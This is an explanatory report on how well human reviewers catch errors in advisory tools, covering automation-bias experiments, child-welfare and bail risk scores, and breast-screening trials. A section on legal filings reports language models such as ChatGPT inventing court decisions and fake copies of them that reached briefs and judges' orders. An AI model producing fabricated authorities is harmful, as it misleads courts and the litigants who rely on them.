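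Software updates are the most common reason a tool's errors change. Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept the advice or forgo the reward and have the answer computed for them. The penalty for accepting wrong advice was four times the reward for accepting right advice. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a new version that was right 85% of the time but made mistakes on objects the old version had got right. They scored lower than workers who kept the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust the system.

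The effect may be weaker in a clinic, because a doctor can examine the patient, whereas the workers could judge the advice only by its track record. But updates can easily introduce new mistakes. The same researchers trained one model to predict reoffending on 200 cases and another on 5,000. The second ranked people better, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.68, yet it was wrong on 28% of the cases that the first got right. Few real updates involve such a large increase in training data, so the usual share of new mistakes is probably lower.

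A change of population can shift the joint error rate even when the tool and the reviewers stay the same. Take the tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity from the start of this report, and suppose that clinicians correct 90% of its false alarms and 25% of its misses, and never overturn its correct advice. Among 10,000 patients of whom 2% are ill, the tool produces 40 misses and 980 false alarms. After review, 30 misses and 98 false alarms remain, a joint error rate of about 1.3%. If 20% are ill, the tool produces 400 misses and 800 false alarms. After review, 300 misses and 80 false alarms remain, a joint error rate of 3.8%. The tool's own error rate rises only from 10.2% to 12%, but the joint rate roughly triples because more of the tool's errors are now misses, which clinicians rarely catch. A hospital could anticipate this increase if it knew the tool's sensitivity and specificity,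 but not if it knew only the joint error rate from a ward with a different share of ill patients.

Workload acts mostly through a, the share of the tool's errors that reviewers miss. Suppose the tool is wrong in 15% of cases and the original reviewers miss half of those errors, giving a joint error of about 10%. If a backlog halves their time and they start to miss 70% of the tool's errors, the joint error rises to 13%, above the 12% they achieved alone with more time. They would probably also do worse alone under the same pressure. If review stops working and they approve everything, a is 100%, b is zero, and the joint error equals e, the tool's own error rate.

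### What the override rate adds

Software can log overrides automatically, so an organisation may know how often its staff depart from the advice even if it has measured nothing else. The override rate alone is a poor guide to how accurate the final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a tool that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. Every final decision is right if they override only its mistakes, but only a third are right if they override only its good advice.

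The error rate of the final decisions is at least the tool's error rate minus the override rate, because each override can correct at most one mistake. If a benefits tool is wrong in 15% of cases and caseworkers override it in 3%, at least 12% of the final decisions are wrong, even if every override corrects a mistake. An agency could calculate this minimum without studying its staff, but only if it knew the tool's error rate.

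### When errors become rare

The worked example holds a and b fixed while e changes, but real reviewers adjust. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, though less than its reliability warrants. So as e falls, reviewers probably accept more of the remaining mistakes and reject less of the good advice. This is the control problem Zerilli and co-authors describe, and the formula gives an idea of how much harm it can cause.

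Suppose an update halves a tool's error rate from 10% to 5%, and reviewers wrongly override 3% of its correct outputs both before and after. If reviewers used to miss half of the tool's mistakes, they would have to miss 97% of them before the joint error returned to its old level, so complacency could waste part of the improvement but probably not all of it. If they used to miss only 10%, missing 17% would cancel the whole gain. Growing complacency can therefore cancel the gain most easily where review was working well, which is where organisations are most likely to cite review as a reason not to test. Experiments are needed to show how much the two reviewer error rates change after an update, and the possibility of such changes is another reason not to apply one version's joint error to the next.

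An average joint error can also hide harm. Earlier studies of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms had found that, on average, it helped or made no difference. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the readings of 50 professionals on 180 mammograms and warned that common methods of assessment may miss such effects. Testers who report E should therefore report it by type of case and by the reviewers' skill as well as overall.

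### Do people and tools together beat the better of the two?

In the invented example, the joint error is lower than the tool's own error only if e is above about 6%. Below that, the reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, so the tool would do better alone. Above 19%, the reviewers would do better without the tool. The reviewers and the tool together do better than either alone only between those two values. Researchers call this synergy and have pooled many experiments to see how often it occurs.

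The best-known analysis, published by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 comparisons between a person working with an AI system and whichever of the two did better alone. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, and by 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options. The pairs did beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. They did worse than the AI system alone, by 0.54, when the system was better than people, but did better than both when people were better than the system, beating people alone by 0.46.

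Those experiments predate most of the AI systems now in use, but a newer analysis found similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature on generative AI, read the papers and extract the numbers. This produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

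AI agents carried out the review, so its own error rate is in question. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI system found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers, but the researchers acknowledge that different models may make the same mistakes. The analysis also mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality, and it leaves out simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about risk scores like PATTERN. The 2024 analysis is more relevant to those scores.

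Where the law requires a person to decide, a court or hospital may reasonably compare that person's performance with and without the tool, rather than against "the better of the two". Both analyses found that, on average, people did better with the tools. But both also found that people gained more when the AI system was better than they were, and the 2026 analysis found this to be the strongest predictor of whether AI helped. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages can't show whether a particular tool is likely to help. Judging that requires the error rates of both the tool and the people who will use it.

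The pairs in these experiments may also perform worse than they need to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn, for example by telling them afterwards which answers were right. Studies that gave them more chance to learn showed somewhat more synergy, though the researchers call the finding tentative. Reviewers in courts and welfare offices seldom get such feedback either, so the pessimistic results may describe their situation fairly well.

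Even researchers who study people working with AI usually don't measure how well the AI performs alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis did. In the others, people using the AI may have done better than people working alone but worse than the AI would have done by itself.

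## Whether people notice wrong advice

Researchers test how often reviewers notice a tool's mistakes by giving them advice that is known to be wrong in some cases. A full test measures reviewers' accuracy with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. Few studies do all three, and some report their results in a way that makes reviewers look more alert than they were.

### The pathology experiment

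Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample holds enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, because too little can cause a false negative. Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged them again after a two-week break with estimates from an AI system that the researchers had trained. About half of the system's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors, which the system made itself rather than the researchers planting them.

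Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference standard, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. The participants made 560 assessments with the AI system's help. In 38 of these (7%), a participant who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. The researchers call this percentage the automation bias rate.

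The 7% is 38 out of all 560 assessments, including those where the system was right and could not have misled anyone. Quoting it as the share of wrong advice that gets past a pathologist therefore uses the wrong denominator. If the system's estimate fell on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images (an invented number), 140 assessments would have come with wrong advice, and 38 out of 140 is 27%. For the joint-error formula, the numerator must include not only these 38 cases but also those where the pathologist was wrong both before and after the wrong advice.

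The system also moved 29 assessments from wrong to right. So switching to the system's answer did slightly more harm than good in judging whether a sample was above or below 25%. A laboratory that looked only at the average error would still have seen a clear benefit, because without time pressure the participants' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and by 11.7 with the system.

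Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the advice. Pathologists often disagree about this estimate, and one pathologist may well give different answers two weeks apart. Nobody in the experiment judged the images twice without the AI system, so the results can't show how many right answers would have turned wrong anyway.

### Planted errors

Other researchers have chosen the errors themselves, so they know how many there were. In 2023, Dratsch and co-authors had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all ten practice images and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did as well as the others when the suggestion was right, at 82%, but rated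 46% correctly when it was wrong.

This result is much more alarming than 7%, but it is also incomplete. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we can't tell from the study how many of those 12 images the radiologists would have misread on their own.

A randomised study by Jabbour and co-authors, also from 2023, did include cases without advice. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed them. Without advice, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model (such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients) lowered it by about 11. The biased model therefore reduced accuracy by about four times as much as the standard one increased it, which is close to the ratio in the invented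 example used to explain the break-even point.

Doctors using language models also seem to have trouble noticing wrong advice. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and co-authors randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations were sound, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% on average across all six cases, and the second scored 73%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group scored about 23 points lower than the first on the other three. The trial was small and had no group without AI advice.

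### Cadets, the public and the refusal of good advice

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure both failures. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The latter group came from nine countries, were 25 or younger and had been to university.

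Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then heard a recommendation from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The table shows the results for the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

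| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation, as a share of all rounds | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting a right recommendation, as a share of all rounds | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

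The 3.9% and 9.0% have the same problem as the pathologists' 7%. Both rates roughly double when calculated only over the rounds in which the advice was wrong. Also excluding rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong would raise them further, because wrong advice could only confirm that answer.

The figures for rejecting good advice probably mean very little. Since the advice was right in about half of the rounds, the cadets received right advice about 258 times, and 229 of those rounds count as rejections. That would be nearly nine in ten, from people who gave the right answer in 77% of their practice rounds. The count probably includes every round in which a cadet did not switch, even when the cadet had identified the aircraft correctly and the adviser agreed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject correct advice more often than they accept incorrect advice, but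 a fair test would use only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

The cadets were less easily misled than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may be the reason, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The statistical model did adjust for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for the three years between the two surveys.

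The researchers told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is sensible in ordinary life, but in this experiment the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random whatever the description said, so the claim of testing made cadets more willing to follow an adviser that was no more accurate. If an organisation publishes how well it has tested a tool, the claim needs to be true because some people may rely on it.

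### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a tool's mistakes comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, the county's tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. At the time, the highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigation.

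For over a year, a technical fault fed the tool wrong information about some families, such as zeros in place of counts of past events. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When they investigated calls whose scores were too low, they offered the family services in more than half of cases, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range.

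The workers had not simply ignored the tool, which would have explained this finding. Among calls that the corrected score would label mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Staff could look up the correct information in the county records that fed the tool, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. It probably also helped that every call reached a worker whatever its score, so staff could notice what the tool had missed, unlike lawyers who never open the lower entries of a ranked list.

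The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have produced, and most of the differences were small. It therefore doesn't show whether staff caught the mistakes that the tool makes when it works as designed. Staff also corrected individual decisions without ending the fault, so careful case-by-case review can protect many families and still leave a broken tool in use for more than a year. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, which implies that they saw odd scores but no pattern.

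A later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared the staff's decisions with a policy of investigating every call the tool scored 15 or more. That policy would have sent investigators to 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. Before the tool was introduced, the gap was 11 points. A cut-off of 15 gives the tool one of its widest gaps, but the workers' gap was narrower than the tool's at every cut-off the researchers tried.

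Interviews with 13 workers and supervisors in 2021 help explain how this happened. Several thought the tool scored families too high if they had used a lot of public services and too low if they had private insurance and therapists. They also pointed out that it didn't properly account for what the caller had alleged. One worker wanted to close a call that had the highest possible score because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing.

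It is harder to say whether these departures from the score corrected errors or introduced them, because there is no agreed standard for a right decision. Measured against the outcomes that the tool predicts, mainly whether someone reports the child again or the child goes into foster care, the tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time and the workers were right 46.5% of the time. The workers rejected this measure. They said that divorced parents sometimes report each other out of spite, and that a teenager may enter foster care after a family quarrel that involves no abuse. They were looking for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a parent on drugs. Cheng and colleagues compare the accuracy test to judging workers on "a game that they are not playing". The objection is fair, but nobody has shown that the workers are more accurate by a standard they would accept.

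### Experience, confidence and time

Experienced people resist wrong advice better than beginners. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues measured how far participants moved towards the AI system's estimate, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average was 0.51, and it fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. This makes a difference of about 0.18 between people with under five years of experience and people with over 15, although only two participants were in the lowest band.

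The mammography results suggest why an organisation could overlook this difference. Radiologists at every level of experience scored about 80% when the software's suggestions were right, and a gap between them appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that observed its staff only when the software was right would have concluded that its trainees were as good as its consultants.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have noticed wrong advice. The pathologists rated their confidence higher with the system's help (3.6 out of 5) than alone (3.3), and those who felt more confident with the system also relied on it more. People who were confident before they saw any advice relied on it slightly less. Asking reviewers whether they are satisfied with their decisions will therefore not identify the cases in which a tool has misled them.

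The pathologists had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong advice turned right answers into wrong ones equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. With the countdown, the participants moved further towards the system's estimate (0.54 on the scale, compared with 0.48 without it), and their mistakes in those 19 cases were larger (off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19). The difference in reliance on the system is better established than the difference in the size of the mistakes, which could be chance because there were so few cases and the spread was so wide.

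A countdown is also only a rough approximation of a busy day. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists feel pressure from the number of cases, and that earlier studies of time pressure are mixed, with some finding that hurried people rely on automation less. They also cite research suggesting that the effort of checking an output may matter even for someone with nothing else to do. This fits the Allegheny findings, where staff had access to the records and time to read them. If a manager doubles the caseload, workers may stop opening the records even though they still have access.

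### Judging the case before seeing the advice

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen report one of the larger experiments on how people use risk scores. They recruited people online and gave each of them descriptions of 40 real defendants or loan applicants. One group of 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, and another group of 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. The risk score was comparable to those that courts use and was wrong as often, and the researchers did not add errors to it.

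Each forecast scored 1 − (p − y)² points, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.75. The table gives the average scores.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
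| People who saw the score and learned each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who made their own prediction first and then revised it did best in both settings. Their improvement over people who simply saw the score was small but statistically significant both times. When the score was higher than the risk people would have estimated unaided, it raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. On a scale where 1 means full reliance on the tool, this racial gap was 0.38 for people who simply saw the score and 0.07 for those who predicted first.

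Most of the benefit was there before people saw the tool's score for the current case, so it did not come from catching the tool's errors. Their first predictions averaged 0.772 for defendants, compared with 0.750 for people who never had the tool, apparently because they had learned how to predict from the scores on earlier cases. Users would presumably learn a faulty tool's errors in the same way. People in this group were also worse than chance at judging the tool's accuracy. Those who had seen it perform better on their 40 cases tended to rate it as less accurate.

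Participants could not reliably judge the tool's accuracy in any of the five conditions that included it, and confidence in their own predictions was not associated with better results in any of them. With one exception, they also did not rely on the tool more when its predictions were better. The test was hard because everyone used the same tool, and its accuracy varied between participants only because they saw different cases. The participants were also members of the public, not judges or loan officers. But apart from professional experience, a judge who sees a few dozen scores and rarely learns how the cases turned out has no better basis for judging a tool's accuracy.

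The Allegheny hotline uses a version of this order. The caseworker gathers the facts, recommends whether to investigate, and only then runs the tool. The supervisor who makes the final decision sees both the recommendation and the tool's result. This may be one reason staff there kept their own view of a case, although no study has compared this arrangement with another. The cadets and the public in the aircraft experiment also answered before they heard any advice, and some of them still switched to the wrong answer. A first judgment gives the reviewer something to compare the advice with, but the reviewer may still abandon that judgment.

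### Explanations and feedback

There is little experimental evidence that seeing a tool's reasons helps reviewers notice when those reasons are bad, though many proposals for oversight rely on this. Green and Chen showed one group which facts about a person had pushed the score up or down, and this group predicted no better than people who saw only the score. In the loans setting, explanations did lead people to rely more on the tool when it was right, which is the exception mentioned above. With defendants, people who had the same kind of explanation relied on the tool less when it was right.

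Jabbour and co-authors tested explanations on a harder problem, a biased model. The explanations marked the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased model, these were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed a problem. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the explanations recovered about 2 of those points, a difference small enough to be chance. The pathologists also saw explanations, including markings of the cells that the system had detected, and the system still led them into errors. However, that experiment did not test how they would have performed without the explanations.

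Explanations might work better if they showed reviewers something they could check. If workers had seen the inputs to the Allegheny score, they could easily have spotted a zero beside "previous referrals" for a family with a thick file. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider that workers might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. They could not test either idea.

In Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned the outcome after every prediction surprisingly did worse than those who only saw the score, and with defendants they did no better than people without the tool. The researchers attributed this to the kind of feedback. A defendant either returns to court or does not, and after seeing the first outcome many participants began to predict 0% or 100%, which brings a large penalty when wrong. This doesn't contradict the tentative finding that people who have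 more chance to learn work better with AI, because one defendant's absconding is almost no evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. Feedback on many cases together, such as how often people with a score of 30% absconded, might teach more, but the experiment did not test it.

### Rare errors

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions in which most people would review a good tool, because the advice was wrong too often. It was wrong about half the time in the aircraft test, for three of the six cases in one arm of the language-model trial, and for 12 of the 40 mammograms. The control problem concerns much rarer mistakes. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If so, these experiments probably understate how often people miss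 a reliable tool's occasional mistakes.

The low stakes in an experiment have the opposite effect. The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit and the online forecasters a bonus of up to two dollars, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer has much more to lose, as does the patient. How far the two effects cancel out is unknown.

Researchers use high error rates so that their experiments contain enough mistakes to measure how often people catch them. If the pathologists' AI system had been wrong once in every 200 assessments, the 560 assessments in the experiment would have contained only about three mistakes.

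## What advisory tools change in courts and hospitals

In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer to every case, but courts often never learn it. A judge setting bail wants to know whether the accused would commit a crime if released. If the accused stays in jail, nobody finds out. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem because the decisions being studied determine which cases have a known right answer, or "label".

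The obvious ways of counting errors are unreliable. A court that tests a risk score only on people its judges released measures the score's errors among people who already looked safe. If it counts every detention as correct, the harshest judge will look the most accurate, since a judge who detains everyone never releases anybody who reoffends.

### A randomised trial of risk scores in Wisconsin

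Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided part of the problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the accused on a signature or demands cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In the trial, judges saw the scores and the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

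Random choice helps because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and this unknown number is N. Judges without the score release 560 of these people on a signature, so they demand cash unnecessarily from N − 560. Judges with the score release 580, so they demand it unnecessarily from N − 580. The score has prevented 20 unnecessary demands, whatever N is. Researchers can directly count the opposite mistake, releasing someone who then commits a crime. The trial can therefore show how much the score changes the judges' error rate, but not the error rate in either group.

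This reasoning depends on the assumptions that the score affects the accused only through the judge's decision and that seeing it in one case does not change how the judge decides the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible. Judges could still learn from the scores and apply the lesson to other cases, as the online forecasters in Green and Chen's experiment apparently did, and this would make the score look less influential than it is.

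The score decided no cases on its own, but the researchers could work out its recommendation for everyone. When a judge released someone, they knew how that person behaved, whatever the score's recommendation. When the judge imposed cash bail and the score also recommended it, both were right or wrong together. The researchers were therefore missing the outcomes they needed only in the 159 of 1,891 cases where the judge imposed cash bail and the score recommended release. By assuming the best and then the worst about how those people would have behaved if released, they could put limits on how the score would compare with the judges.

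Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), a preprint of the same study, gives the counts from which this table is calculated.

| | Judges without the score | Judges with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Signature release against advice to demand cash | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail against advice to release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
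| All cash bail decisions | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The score changed at least one in 18 decisions. It moved some people towards cash bail and others towards release, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed. The table also shows that an override rate alone reveals little about judges' independence. Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in about a quarter of cases, but judges who never saw it disagreed with it only slightly more often, so most of the agreement did not come from seeing it.

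These changes did not make the judges more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in wrongful releases, unnecessary cash bail or the two combined, and describe their estimates as relatively precise. They also looked for cases in which showing the score would help. The best rule they found, showing it only for people who scored high on all three risks, would cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

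Decisions based on the score alone would have been harsher than the judges', requiring cash bail from more people who would have committed no new crime. In the preprint, the researchers report that the score made this mistake more often for non-white than for white arrestees, a gap they did not find in the judges' decisions. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts.

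The judges do clearly better overall than the score alone if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, though the score was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

These interim results come from one county and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. Their definition of a right decision is also crude, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a new crime after a signature release, even if the crime was minor or bail would not have prevented it. Still, the trial tested a tool on real court decisions while judges kept the final say in every case. A court that is legally required to leave decisions to judges can therefore find out whether a tool improves those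 decisions.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Since 2011, Kentucky law has required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and has made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases for a 2018 article, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. She found that judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of people released before trial rose only a little, and the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

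Alex Albright's 2019 paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* found that judges were more likely to override the Kentucky default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Stevenson had found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for different trends across the state, but she measured who stayed in jail, while Albright measured the first bail decision. If Albright is right, the judges introduced a disparity that no test of the score alone would have found.

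Neither study was randomised. The Kentucky law also changed other parts of the criminal justice system, so the scores may not explain all the differences between cases before and after it.

Virginia uses a risk score in sentencing, mainly to identify people convicted of nonviolent crimes who could safely avoid prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so the tool influenced them. But the researchers found no robust evidence that people reoffended less as a result, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

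Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long been lenient with them because they consider the young less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may fully accept the prediction. Counting that sentence as an error would treat preventing crime as the only purpose of sentencing. The hotline workers in Allegheny County similarly objected to being judged by outcomes they were not trying to predict.

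### Invented citations in filings and orders

Invented citations are easier to identify than wrong bail decisions. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith.

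Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal cases involving material invented by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. The exceptions are a few decisions by judges in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

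Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The total is therefore weaker evidence of how well professionals review drafts than it first appears.

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Lawyers' use of AI seems to have grown over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If both trends are real, the chance that a draft contains an invented case has probably fallen a good deal.

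Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. His database held 1,455 on 17 May, and he added 879 in the next six months. Of those, 493 were decided in the third quarter and the first weeks of the fourth, and perhaps another 200 in the last six weeks of the second quarter. The rest must be older decisions that he found late, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

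Charlotin does not think invented citations are a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He is surely right relative to the number of documents that courts receive, but the database can only include inventions that somebody noticed and a court discussed. Hicks describes mistakes that are harder to notice, including arguments that hurt the client, and a court has little reason to write about those. Tools built for lawyers also make mistakes, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the Stanford error rates and a 2026 federal appeals case, *United States v. Farris*, as evidence.

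Invented material has also reached judges' own orders. 610 KONA's *AI In the Courtroom Leads to Epic Disasters, Thousands of Cases 'Rejected'* describes a Mississippi order, drafted with AI, that named parties who did not exist and quoted fictional law. The corrected order still cited a nonexistent precedent. In October 2025, US Senator Charles Grassley published letters from the judge, Henry Wingate, and from Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey who had withdrawn a faulty opinion. The judges wrote that a law clerk and an intern had used AI tools and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

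In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on invented cases. A lawyer for one side had apparently drafted the order, so the fake cases got past both a lawyer and a judge. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, and both had the training, authority and professional duty to do it. The ruling is good evidence against assuming that a signature means somebody checked, although we can't infer from it how often nobody does.

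### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that an advisory tool can improve real decisions comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that system or to one in which AI software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

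*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which concern interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The numbers of cancers found at screening in the table are calculated from the other figures.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
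|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI in the MASAI trial found more cancers without recalling more healthy women, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that their reading workload fell by 44%. Earlier experiments with planted errors showed that bad suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. Some of the software's errors may well have misled the MASAI radiologists too, but the benefits outweighed those errors.

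The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the evidence on interval cancers. The difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the new system was no more than 20% worse, and it did, with a plausible range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had about 76 more detected at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Many of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early might save lives, or it might lead to treatment that some women never needed. Two years of follow-up can't show which. Screening has its own version of the selective-labels problem, because nobody learns how a treated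 cancer would have developed without treatment.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis that checked for harm among the trial's first 80,033 women. It found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The improvement was not quite statistically significant, but the result was enough to show that having fewer radiologists look did not cause more cancers to be missed.

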